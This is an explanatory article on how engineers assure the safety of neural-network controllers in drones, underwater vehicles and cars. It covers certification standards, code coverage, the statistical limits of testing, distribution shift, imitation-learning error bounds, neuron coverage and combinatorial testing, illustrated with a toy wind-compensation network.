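# Safety assurance of neural-network controllers in drones, underwater vehicles and cars

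## How learned components steer drones, underwater vehicles and cars

Safety assurance is the work of showing that a machine is acceptably unlikely to cause harm in its intended use. For decades, engineers have done this for the software in aircraft and cars with methods that assume a person wrote it line by line. That assumption no longer holds for all the software in drones, underwater vehicles and cars, because some of it now consists of neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with thousands to many millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training algorithm sets by working through examples. A learned component is any part of a vehicle's software whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of written rules.

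Learned components do two main jobs, perception and control. A perception network uses camera, sonar or other sensor data to estimate the vehicle's surroundings or position. A controller turns that estimate into commands such as a turn, a speed or motor thrust. Programmers still write most controllers by hand, but a neural network can do this job too.

### One control cycle

*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a racing drone that uses neural networks for the first and last steps of its control cycle. In April 2025 it beat three human world champions in Abu Dhabi, flying at up to 100 km/h with a single forward camera and inertial sensors (accelerometers and gyroscopes) on board. In each cycle, a perception network marks the pixels in a camera image that belong to a race gate. Ordinary code then compares the marked gates with a map of the track and combines the result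 with the inertial readings and a model of how the drone flies to estimate the drone's state. A second, much smaller network, with three layers of 64 neurons, turns that estimate directly into motor commands 500 times a second, so even at top speed the drone travels less than 6 cm between commands.

The controller in PX4, an open-source autopilot that many drone builders use, is normally hand-written code. PX4's *Controller Diagrams* describes it as a cascade. One stage compares the drone's position with the target position and outputs a target velocity, the next turns that velocity into a target tilt, the next turns the tilt into a rate of rotation, and so on down to the thrust of each motor. Each stage is a simple formula that multiplies the current error by a constant, and some add terms for the accumulated error and for how fast the error is changing. An engineer can plot, tune and test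 each stage separately.

Hegre, Rehberg and colleagues (2025), in *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers*, replaced the whole cascade with one network. It takes 15 numbers as input, listed in PX4's *Neural Networks*: three for the position error, six for the drone's orientation, three for its velocity and three for its rotation. It outputs four motor forces. The network has two hidden layers, of 64 and 32 neurons, and about 3,200 weights in total. The flight controller runs it 650 times a second, taking 93.4 microseconds each time. Hegre and colleagues used the ordinary controllers for takeoff and landing and switched to the network in mid-air, so the ordinary controllers also served as a backup. In August 2026, PX4's *Neural Network Control* listed two such modules, both labelled "experimental".

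Cars run the same cycle. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, give the example of automatic emergency braking. Sensors feed a model of the surroundings, which holds the position, outline and motion of each nearby car or cyclist. A decision module uses the model to assess the situation, and the system overrides the driver and brakes. In the systems they described, networks usually did the perception and more conventional software did the planning. Nvidia's experimental DAVE-2 system instead used one network from camera image to steering. The more of the cycle a single network covers, the fewer intermediate quantities an engineer can inspect. If the system estimates a cyclist's position separately, an engineer can at least check that estimate against the cyclist's actual position.

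### Air, water and road

| | Drone | Underwater vehicle | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sensors | Camera, inertial sensors, satellite positioning | Sonar, depth gauge, inertial sensors, camera at close range | Cameras, radar, often lidar (laser ranging) |
| Main disturbances | Wind, gusts, glare | Currents, murky water | Other traffic, pedestrians, rain, glare |
| Link to people | Radio | Sound under water, radio at the surface | A driver at the wheel, or a mobile network |
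| When in doubt | Hover, return or land | Surface | Brake, pull over, stop |

The last row matters most for safety, because a vehicle with a good fallback can tolerate a worse controller. A small multi-rotor drone has several fallbacks. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* ranks them by severity, from a warning through holding position, returning home and landing to cutting the motors. By default, the drone first hovers for a set time so that the operator can step in. If the drone loses its position in autonomous flight, PX4 tries fallbacks that need progressively less information. It tries to return home if it has a valid global position, lands if it has only a local one, and otherwise descends.

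Satellite positioning signals and ordinary radio do not reach a vehicle under water, so operators communicate with it by sound, which carries little data. Sound travels through water at roughly 1,500 metres a second, so a message to a vehicle 3 km away and its reply take four seconds in total. That is too long for an operator to correct a steering error. Surfacing is a good fallback in open water, but not under ice or a ship.

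Of the three vehicles, a car has the least room for error. Rueß and Burton point out that emergency braking has to happen faster than a person can react, which rules out a human fallback, and that braking at the wrong moment can itself cause severe harm. Such mistimed braking can happen when lens flare distorts the video image or when manhole covers produce radar echoes where there is no obstacle.

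### How engineers check conventional software

A vehicle's operating envelope is the full set of conditions in which its makers intend it to work, such as the wind strength, visibility and type of road. In standards, the written definition of that envelope is called the operational design domain. A specification is a precise statement of what the system must do or must never do, against which the system can be checked.

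Aviation has the most detailed process for checking software. American, European and Canadian authorities approve airborne software mainly under DO-178C (*Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility*, 2023). This standard sorts software into levels from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety, and level A has the strictest requirements. Small drones rarely go through this process, but it shows what full conventional safety evidence looks like.

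This illustration uses a made-up ten-line rule for a drone in wind. Wind speed is in metres per second, battery charge is in per cent, and the angle is how many degrees the drone must lean into the wind to stay in place.

```
 1  def respond(wind, sensor_failed, battery):
 2      # R1: land if the wind sensor fails or wind exceeds 10
 3      if sensor_failed or wind > 10:
 4          return "land"
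 5      # R2: return home below 20 per cent battery
 6      if battery < 20:
 7          return "return home"
 8      # R3: otherwise lean by 0.2 times wind squared
 9      angle = 0.2 * wind * wind
10      return angle
```

R1 to R3 are requirements. DO-178C requires developers to trace every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to code (*Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, 2023). Reviewers can compare line 9 with R3 and see that they agree. Testers then write tests from the requirements, without looking at the code, and check the outputs.

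The software may still contain code that no requirement calls for. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), which NASA published on DO-178C's predecessor, explains the remedy. Engineers run the requirements-based tests, record which parts of the code ran, and investigate the rest. Coverage is the share of a defined set that the tests have exercised, and in structural coverage that set consists of parts of the code. Statement coverage, which applies to levels A to C, requires every statement to run at least once. Decision coverage, which applies to levels A and B, requires every decision to come out both true and false.

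Line 3 shows why level A requires more. One test with a failed sensor and one with a working sensor, both in a 6 m/s wind, produce both outcomes of the decision, but they would give the same results if the programmer had forgotten "or wind > 10". Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) would expose this omission because it requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Line 3 therefore needs one more test, with a working sensor in a 12 m/s wind.

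Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) needs at least *n* + 1 tests for a decision with *n* conditions, while trying every combination needs 2 to the power *n*. Hayhurst and colleagues cite airborne code with more than 36 conditions in one expression. For 36 conditions, MC/DC needs at least 37 tests. Trying every combination needs about 69 billion, which would take nearly 22 years at a hundred tests a second. NASA lists ISO 26262, the car industry's functional-safety standard, among those that call for MC/DC in the most safety-critical code.

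All of this relies on the fact that hand-written programs change their behaviour at branches. A tester who has run every branch has therefore tested the places where the behaviour changes.

### A network in place of line 9

Now suppose that a team drops the formula in line 9 and trains a small network on recorded pairs of wind speed and correct angle, all from days with winds between 0 and 5 m/s. The neurons are ReLUs (rectified linear units), which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Training might produce this:

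```
h1 = max(0, wind)
h2 = max(0, wind - 2.5)
angle = 0.5 * h1 + 1.0 * h2
```

The network gives the exact angle at 0, 2.5 and 5 m/s and is never more than a third of a degree off in between.

A single test at 1 m/s runs all three lines, so statement coverage is complete after one flight. But the second neuron output zero in that test, so the tester learned nothing about it. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found the same problem in real networks. For most of the networks they tried, one randomly picked input ran 100 per cent of the code but activated fewer than 10 per cent of the neurons. This finding does not depend on the networks of 2017, because network code is a few loops of multiplication and addition, with the behaviour stored in the numbers. Pei and colleagues proposed counting active neurons instead, a measure called neuron coverage.

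Review also fails, because nobody can say whether a single weight, such as the 1.0 in the last line, is correct on its own. If we double the numbers inside the second neuron, so that it computes max(0, 2 × wind − 5), and change the 1.0 to 0.5, the network gives exactly the same angle at every wind speed. A reviewer therefore has to check the weights together, which is practical for three lines of arithmetic but not for 3,200 weights. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) concludes that developers cannot meet DO-178C's traceability objectives for a trained model.

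Requirement R3 covered 7 m/s, but the recorded pairs do not, since none is above 5 m/s. Rueß and Burton observe that the data have become the specification, and they specify behaviour only at the points they contain. Everything the network does elsewhere is unintended function in DO-178C's sense, but there is no unexecuted line of code to reveal it.

If a network has only one input, the team can plot its output over the whole envelope and compare it with the correct output. This is impractical for the PX4 network, which has 15 inputs. Testing ten values per input would require 10^15 combinations, which would take the flight controller about 3,000 years to compute, and the team would still need to know the correct output for each.

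*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) also attributes part of the trouble to neural networks possibly giving different outputs for the same input. This is mistaken for a network whose weights stay fixed after training, which is the usual case in vehicles. The network above is as repeatable as line 9. Repeating a test shows that the angle at 7 m/s is always 8 degrees, but not whether 8 degrees is a good angle.

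Dmitriev and colleagues do find a way to satisfy DO-178C at level D, the lowest level with any safety effect. DO-178C drops its objectives for detailed, low-level requirements at that level, so the untraceable weights are not examined. This reading is reasonable, but it does not extend to the higher levels, where a failure would do more harm. EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards, is drafting a machine-learning standard, ED-324, with a target date of December 2026.

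### Trained to 5 m/s, approved to 10

Suppose the authorities approve this drone for winds up to 10 m/s, the limit in R1. At 10 m/s the drone needs to lean by 20 degrees, but the network outputs 0.5 × 10 + 1.0 × 7.5 = 12.5 degrees. The output of a ReLU network like this one follows a straight line past its last bend, while the required angle keeps curving upwards. No programmer made a mistake, the training worked, and the code would pass every check.

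Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a network was trained on and those it receives in use. The shift is easy to see here because wind speed is a single number and was recorded. It may be harder to see in camera images. Pei and colleagues gave a network on the DAVE-2 platform a road scene, and it correctly steered left. Given a slightly darker version of the same scene, it steered right, into the guardrail. Few people drafting an operating envelope would have listed the two brightness levels as separate conditions.

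How much a wrong output matters depends on what happens next. An open-loop analysis looks at one run of the network on one input, as in the comparison of 12.5 with 20 degrees. A closed-loop analysis follows how the network and the vehicle's motion affect each other over time. According to *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* (Tran, Xiang and Johnson, 2020), the specification for a network alone usually constrains its outputs, while the specification for a controlled vehicle constrains the vehicle's state, such as its position.

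In closed loop, the toy drone leans too little, so the wind pushes it backwards. As it picks up speed, the air flows past it more slowly and pushes less, until the 12.5-degree lean is just enough to balance an airflow of about 7.9 m/s. The drone then drifts downwind at a steady 2.1 m/s, or more than 100 metres in a minute. If it also measured its position and leaned harder as the error grew, it might hold its place despite the bad angle. Feedback can therefore make a large open-loop error harmless. But small errors can also build up in closed loop, carrying a vehicle step by step into states that its training data never contained, where the network's next outputs are worse.

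### Three gaps

"The network was never trained for this" can describe several different failures of evidence, and they call for different repairs.

One gap lies between the training data and the operating envelope. The drone's training data cover winds up to 5 m/s, but its envelope extends to 10 m/s. More recordings on windy days would help, but gaps also occur within the range the data cover. For example, a team may have plenty of data on strong wind and on low sun, but none on strong wind at sunset.

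There can also be a gap between the tests and the operating envelope, even when the training data are complete. If the team adds flights in 10 m/s wind to the training data but tests only on calm days, the drone may fly very well in that wind, but the team has no evidence that it does. A team that never trained above 5 m/s but tests at 10 m/s will find the fault. The fault stays hidden when a team splits one dataset at random into a part for training and a part for testing, a habit that Pei and colleagues described in 2017. Both parts of the drone's data then stop at 5 m/s, the network passes with errors under a third of a degree, and the result appears to show that the drone is safe up to 10 m/s.

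The last gap is between the written envelope and the real world. A limit such as "wind up to 10 m/s" omits the gust at the corner of a building and does not specify whether 10 is an average or a peak. Rueß and Burton call surroundings that nobody can fully specify an open context, and add that it may drift after approval, as new kinds of vehicle appear on the road or a harbour silts up. They divide conditions into known safe, known unsafe, unknown safe and unknown unsafe. Tests make unknown conditions known, but only those that someone thought to test. Even a thousand more flights inside the written envelope would not reveal the gust at the corner. Records from actual use could reveal it, and until then the operator can keep the drone away from buildings.

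## What a finite number of tests can show

Suppose the team retrains its drone on winds up to 10 m/s, flies it in every wind the envelope allows, and sees no failures. This result is encouraging, but a drone that fails on average once in 10,000 hours will usually have no failures in its first 100 hours either. A longer record without failures would let the team claim a lower failure rate.

### The 3/n bound

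Let *p* be the probability that the drone fails in one trial, where a trial can be a flight, an hour or a mile. If the trials are independent, so that one outcome does not change the odds of the next, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A high failure rate makes a long clean run unlikely. Engineers therefore rule out every *p* that would have given the run less than a 5 per cent chance, and the largest *p* left over satisfies

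(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Here, "95 per cent confidence" means that a drone with a failure rate above 3/*n* would fail at least once in *n* tests with a probability of at least 95 per cent.

For a target of one failure per million flight hours, the team needs 3 million hours without a failure, which would take a fleet of 1,000 drones flying 8 hours a day 375 days. For a target of one failure per billion hours, it needs 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take the same fleet more than 1,000 years.

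A single failure during testing raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the test must last 4.7 million hours instead of 3 million. Good drones are also likely to fail the test. One that fails exactly once per million hours has only a 5 per cent chance of completing 3 million hours without a failure. To have a 90 per cent chance, a drone must fail only about once in 28 million hours, so a manufacturer that relies on this test needs a drone about 28 times as reliable as it hopes to claim.

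### Miles for a car

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive without a death to show that its fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the fleet would need to drive 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

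Real cars will have some fatal crashes, so the team has to estimate the fatality rate instead of waiting for a long run without a death. The relative uncertainty of a count falls only in inverse proportion to its square root. Estimating the rate to within 20 per cent therefore requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the fatality rate of human drivers.

| Aim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
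|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than this, with no failures seen | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than human drivers', with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

If the cars were only 5 per cent safer than people, detecting the difference in deaths would take 215 billion miles.

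Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety". They are right about deaths if safety has to be proven before the cars go on sale. Their conclusion is less clear for injuries and crashes, which are so much more common that a large fleet can record enough of them to estimate their rates. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously by 2015. Their successors at Waymo had passed 20 million by 2020, and robotaxis have driven far more since.

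The human benchmark is also a weak point because the human rate varies a great deal with conditions, as Koopman (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion. A company can make its cars look safer by comparing their record on easy routes with a human average that includes hard ones.

### Failure rates too low to test

The target in civil aviation is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that even at this rate, a single system would have about a one-in-ten chance of causing such a failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. An aircraft has many systems, so the overall chance is higher.

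In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long a test would have to run before the first failure. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails. Even with 10,000 copies on test at once, engineers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. They then examined ways to avoid such long tests.

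Engineers can test a program, fix each bug as it appears, and extrapolate the falling failure rate. In one set of experimental data, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Later bugs take longer to find because the frequent ones show up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

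Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails independently on one input in a million, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict, because some inputs are harder for every version. The same problem should affect neural networks. If three networks learn from the same calm-day recordings, none of them will have learned about strong wind.

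Testing faster than real time helps for slow systems. If a program takes one input a day and a computer can test an input in a tenth of a second, testing to Butler and Finelli's target takes 1.3 years. A flight controller takes ten or more inputs a second, so it gains little from this approach. Simulators can now run many copies of a vehicle in parallel, but the result then depends on how well the simulator matches the real vehicle.

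Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which treats the unknown failure rate as something to hold beliefs about and update. For an observer who starts with no knowledge, the chance that a system with *t* clean hours behind it survives another *s* hours is

*t* / (*t* + *s*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is one in two, and the chance of another million is about one in a thousand. A good track record in development adds little. If a company's last ten projects all met their targets, the corresponding formula still gives the next one a 1-in-12 chance of missing.

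Both papers were about hand-written software, but neither argument depends on how the software was produced. In the same mailing-list discussion, Ladkin (2025) complains that Kalra and Paddock repeated the 1993 conclusions without citing either paper.

One option is to require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini mention a British nuclear guideline under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so designers have to add separate protection.

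### Independence and the operational profile

The 3/*n* bound assumes that the trials are independent, that they come from the operational profile (how often each condition occurs in use), and that the software stays the same. All three assumptions are doubtful for a learned component.

If 1,000 drones with identical network weights fly over the same city on the same clear afternoon, the 1,000 flights test the controller in only one afternoon's weather. A fault that occurs only when the sun is low will not appear in any of them. Camera frames taken a tenth of a second apart are even less independent than these flights.

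Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, calculated how doubt about independence affects confidence in a claim. Their example is a monitor that either allows a car's planned move or intervenes, and the claim is that it errs less than once in 100 decisions. As error-free decisions accumulate, the confidence that an assessor can safely state first rises and then falls towards zero, because a very long error-free run could also come from a poor monitor that has only operated in easy conditions. The fall is a worst case, but it is a good reason to do further testing on different roads.

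The operational profile matters because a vehicle's failure rate depends on the conditions it operates in. Suppose a drone fails once per 100 hours in winds above 8 m/s and never in lighter winds. If the strong winds make up one test hour in 10,000, the drone fails once per million hours and meets its target. On a coast where they make up one hour in 100, it fails once per 10,000 hours.

An engineer can see from line 3 of the hand-written program that wind matters, and can make sure that the tests include enough of it. But nobody has a full list of what matters for a perception network. Even a slight change in brightness mattered for the DAVE-2 network.

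### What a retrained network inherits

Koopman's first objection to the mileage calculation is that every software update "potentially invalidates previous experience". The toy drone shows why. Suppose the team retrains its two-neuron network on winds from 0 to 10 m/s and gets this:

```
h1 = max(0, wind)
h2 = max(0, wind - 5)
angle = 1.0 * h1 + 2.0 * h2
```

After retraining, the drone leans by the correct 20 degrees in a 10 m/s wind. But at 2.5 m/s it now leans by 2.5 degrees instead of the correct 1.25, which the old network produced exactly. The team may have thousands of flight hours without a failure at 2.5 m/s, but they all come from the old network. A programmer who adds a branch for strong wind can show that the code for light wind hasn't changed, but training adjusts all the weights together, so the team can't show that any part of the network is unchanged.

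Littlewood and Strigini call the possible harm from a bad fix "unbounded", and see a long run without failure as the only way to gain confidence in the fix. Frequent updates prevent such long runs. If the team retrains every week, its 1,000 drones log 56,000 hours per version, and the 3/*n* bound never falls below one failure per 19,000 hours.

As a partial defence, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) suggest in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that a simple safety system with no learned parts may keep the whole vehicle's failure rate roughly constant while the network changes. They admit that this is only an approximation, because a new network also changes which mistakes the safety system has to catch.

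### Letting earlier evidence count

Conservative Bayesian inference is an attempt to count some of the earlier evidence after a system changes, because discarding it all after every change is wasteful. Keeping all of it would be reckless.

Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a prior, a full curve of how likely each failure rate seemed before the tests. When the tests produce few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the prior, and hardly anyone can justify its whole shape. Zhao and colleagues ask the assessor for much less, such as "I am 90 per cent confident that the rate is below one in ten million". Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method reports the lowest confidence that any of them gives after the tests.

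Call the assessor's confidence θ, the rate it refers to ε, and the rate the team wants to claim *p*, which must be higher than ε. For a clean record, the worst curve puts all of θ exactly at ε and the rest just above *p*. Bayes' theorem then gives

confidence = θ(1 − ε)^*n* / [θ(1 − ε)^*n* + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)^*n*]

Suppose an assessor is already 90 per cent confident that the drone is ten times better than its target of one failure per million hours. Reaching 95 per cent confidence that it meets the target then takes about 830,000 failure-free hours, or 104 days for the fleet instead of 375. This 95 per cent is a degree of belief that the failure rate is low enough, while the 95 per cent in the 3/*n* version describes how often a drone worse than the target would have failed the test.

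The gain depends almost entirely on the prior. An assessor who starts with 50 per cent confidence needs 3.3 million hours, more than the simple bound requires. One who starts at 95 per cent needs no flights, because they already have the confidence that the tests were meant to establish. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that high prior confidence could reduce road testing of cars to a feasible level. It could do so for modest targets, but for a target of one failure per billion hours, an equally strong prior still leaves 830 million hours of testing, or about 95,000 vehicle-years.

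The prior therefore needs good evidence of its own. Zhao and colleagues suggest getting it from simulation results and from verification of the simple safety systems, which engineers can check by conventional methods.

Evidence from one setting can also count in another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) uses the example of a car that has driven in a city through the winter and will now drive there in summer. Weather and traffic data suggest that 14 per cent of winter scenarios and 9 per cent of summer scenarios are adverse, so the assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous. At that level of confidence, a thousand failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, adding the winter record raises confidence from 0.844 to 0.899, and further winter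 driving adds little.

That is a modest result for a favourable case, in which the software stays fixed and weather data are available. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. Zhao and colleagues extend the method to new versions, but the assessor then has to state how the new failure rate relates to the old one. For a retrained network, even the claim that it is no worse than before is in doubt, since the toy network got better at 10 m/s but worse at 2.5 m/s.

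### When the controller causes the shift

The controller itself can also cause distribution shift, when its small errors build up in closed loop.

Errors are known to compound in imitation learning, which trains a network to copy an expert, such as a human driver, from recordings. A good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain little else. If the network makes a small error, the car drifts 20 cm to the side. The network was trained on few examples from there, so its next error is larger, and soon the car is a metre off, where the recordings contain no examples.

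Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a bound on the damage. Suppose the network disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of the steps along the expert's own path, a drive lasts *T* steps, and each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (bad). The network's expected total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most

ε*T*²

One factor of *T* arises because the network has *T* chances to make a first mistake, which gives about ε*T* in expectation. The other arises because a network that has left the familiar path may get every remaining step wrong, up to *T* steps in all.

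With ε at one in 10,000, the average number of extra bad steps is at most 1 in a drive of 100 steps and at most 100 in a drive of 1,000 steps. A vehicle that steers itself back on course after an error will have far fewer.

The square also increases the number of recorded steps needed for testing. By the 3/*n* bound, 30,000 independent recorded steps without a disagreement support an ε of one in 10,000. To guarantee no more than one extra bad step in a 1,000-step drive, the team needs an ε of one in a million, which requires 3 million independent steps without a disagreement.

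The remedy is to collect data along the learner's own path. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) proposed a procedure for this called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The partly trained network drives, and an expert marks the correct command at each point. The team adds these examples to the data, retrains the network and repeats the cycle. The data then include the view from 20 cm off centre and the command that steers the vehicle back.

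The extra loss grows in proportion to *T* instead of *T*², provided the expert could recover from any single mistake within a few steps. This better bound does not apply if one mistake can put the car in a ditch. The method also requires letting a half-trained network drive, so teams often use a simulator or a safety driver. Reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error, automatically collects data along the path the controller takes.

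### Tests that use structure and physics

The bounds on failure rates assume that tests are drawn at random, and they use no information about how the vehicle works internally. Engineers usually know more than that, and their knowledge can replace many tests.

The weights of the retrained toy network show that its output bends at 0 and 5 m/s and runs straight in between. Suppose the team also knows from the physics of drag how sharply the required angle can curve, though not the angle itself. The team flies the drone at 0, 5 and 10 m/s and finds the lean correct each time. Given the limit on curvature, a straight line and a curve that meet at both ends of a 5 m/s interval can differ by at most 1.25 degrees in between. The three flights therefore show that the lean is within 1.25 degrees of the required angle at every steady wind speed in the envelope. By comparison, 3,000 flights at random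 wind speeds, all within 1.25 degrees, would show only that fewer than one flight in 1,000 goes outside that limit.

A team can reduce the number of tests it needs by asking a narrower question, even if it knows nothing about the inside of the network. Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues (2024) used *SAVER*, a software toolbox, to check whether a small network's output stays within a set limit for 99.9 per cent of its inputs. Estimating the whole distribution of outputs required 3,800,452 samples, while looking only at the most extreme output in the sample required 12,510.

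When Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues tried to tighten the limit of 20,000, they could lower it to about 770 with the large sample but only to about 16,200 with the small one. Both methods also require independent samples from a known distribution of inputs, which a team can arrange on a computer but not on a road.

The structure of a real controller is harder to determine. The PX4 network has 15 inputs and 96 hidden neurons, and each neuron can add a bend, so there are far too many straight pieces to find by eye. Random testing can easily miss a piece where the controller fails. In one aircraft collision-avoidance network, 1.5 million simulated encounters did not reveal rare failures. This is consistent with the 3/*n* bound, since that many tests without a failure rule out only failure rates above one in 500,000.

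## Measuring how much of the operating envelope the data and tests cover

A team that has simulated 1.5 million encounters without a failure can use coverage measures to look for what those encounters left out. For ordinary code, engineers count the statements and branches that the tests have run. For vehicles with learned components, researchers have counted neurons, combinations of operating conditions, and small regions of the network's input.

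### Counting neurons

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) likens neuron coverage, the measure proposed in *DeepXplore*, to statement coverage. A set of tests covers a neuron if at least one test pushes the neuron's output above a threshold *t*:

neuron coverage = (neurons with an output above *t* in at least one test) / (all neurons)

Suppose the drone team trains a wind network with four hidden neurons and gets this:

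```
h1 = max(0, wind)
h2 = max(0, wind - 2.5)
h3 = max(0, wind - 5)
h4 = max(0, wind - 7.5)
angle = 0.5 * h1 + 1.0 * h2 + 0.5 * h3 + 4.0 * h4
```

With *t* at zero, a test at 1 m/s activates only h1, so coverage is 25 per cent. A test at 6 m/s activates three neurons (75 per cent), and a test at 8 m/s activates all four. At 8 m/s the drone leans by 13 degrees, close to the correct 12.8, so this single flight passes and gives full coverage. But at 10 m/s the drone leans by 25 degrees instead of 20. The weight on h3 is too small and the weight on h4 is too large, and at 8 m/s the two errors nearly cancel. Activating a neuron once shows little about what it contributes at other activation levels.

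A higher threshold makes the measure stricter. With *t* at 1, the tester needs a wind above 8.5 m/s to cover h4. With *t* at 3, no wind in the envelope covers h4, because its output never exceeds 2.5. Pei and colleagues used a threshold of 0.75 on three networks that read handwritten digits. A standard set of 10,000 test images covered only 57.7, 76.4 and 83.6 per cent of their neurons. Yet *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered close to 100 per cent, and reports that unusual behaviour still turned up after coverage was complete. Different thresholds probably explain much of the difference in coverage.

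Part of the case for neuron coverage comes from DeepXplore, a method that searches for faults using several networks trained for the same job. It alters an input step by step until the networks disagree and more neurons become active. If the networks disagree, at least one is wrong, so nobody has to label the altered input, but the method cannot find a fault that all the networks share. Pei and colleagues found that rewarding coverage made the resulting failures more varied.

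A test set that produces more varied failures does not necessarily find more faults. Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) argued in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* that inputs altered to fool a network exist almost everywhere in its input space, so a search for them will succeed whether or not it also raises coverage. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested the link between coverage and fault detection more directly in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They took algorithms that generate misleading inputs and added a reward for activating a wider range of neurons. Test sets with higher coverage exposed fewer faults, contained inputs that were less natural and biased the networks' outputs towards a few answers. This is strong evidence against using neuron coverage as a target when generating tests.

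Defenders of the approach have responded with finer measures. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) describes DeepGauge, which distinguishes a neuron's main working range from its corner cases. One of its measures divides the range of outputs that each neuron produced in training into sections and counts how many the tests reach. If the team splits the range of h4, from 0 to 2.5, into five sections, then to reach all five it has to include a test between 9.5 and 10 m/s. That test would expose the fault, because the drone leans 4 to 5 degrees too far at those speeds.

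This works well for the toy network because it has only one input, so each output of h4 corresponds to one wind speed. The PX4 network has 15 inputs, so very different flight conditions can give a neuron the same output. Its 96 hidden neurons have five sections each, or 480 in total. Every test reaches one section per active neuron, so a small set of tests could reach most of the 480.

Researchers have not settled on a replacement for neuron coverage. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) still divides coverage into main and boundary regions and adds a measure for whole layers. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (January 2026) critically reviews another layer-wise measure. A low score is more informative than a high one because it shows that the tests left part of the network idle, while a high score gives little information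 about which winds, roads or depths the tests included.

### Counting combinations of conditions

A team can also count the combinations of conditions in the operating envelope, without examining the network. Suppose a team testing an underwater vehicle for pipeline inspection picks three values each for surface weather, light, depth and speed. That gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations. Five values each would give 625. If the team expanded the list to ten factors, adding some such as water clarity, current and type of seabed, three values each would give 59,049 combinations. Testing them all would take nearly seven years at an hour per trial.

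Combinatorial testing reduces this number by requiring only that every pair of values occur together in some test. For the grid of 81, nine tests are enough:

| Test | Surface weather | Light | Depth | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calm | Day | 2 m | 0.5 m/s |
| 2 | Calm | Dusk | 10 m | 1 m/s |
| 3 | Calm | Night | 50 m | 2 m/s |
| 4 | Choppy | Day | 10 m | 2 m/s |
| 5 | Choppy | Dusk | 50 m | 0.5 m/s |
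| 6 | Choppy | Night | 2 m | 1 m/s |
| 7 | Rough | Day | 50 m | 1 m/s |
| 8 | Rough | Dusk | 2 m | 2 m/s |
| 9 | Rough | Night | 10 m | 0.5 m/s |

Any two entries from different columns, such as "rough" and "2 m", appear together in exactly one row. The reduction in tests grows with the number of factors. For ten factors with three values each, 15 tests can cover every pair, while covering every combination would take 59,049.

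The method finds a fault reliably only if one or two conditions are enough to trigger it. The nine tests include rough weather at night, rough weather at 2 m, and night at 2 m, but not all three together. That combination could well be the dangerous one, because waves rock the vehicle near the surface while its own lamp provides the only light. Covering every combination of three conditions would include it, but would require 27 tests.

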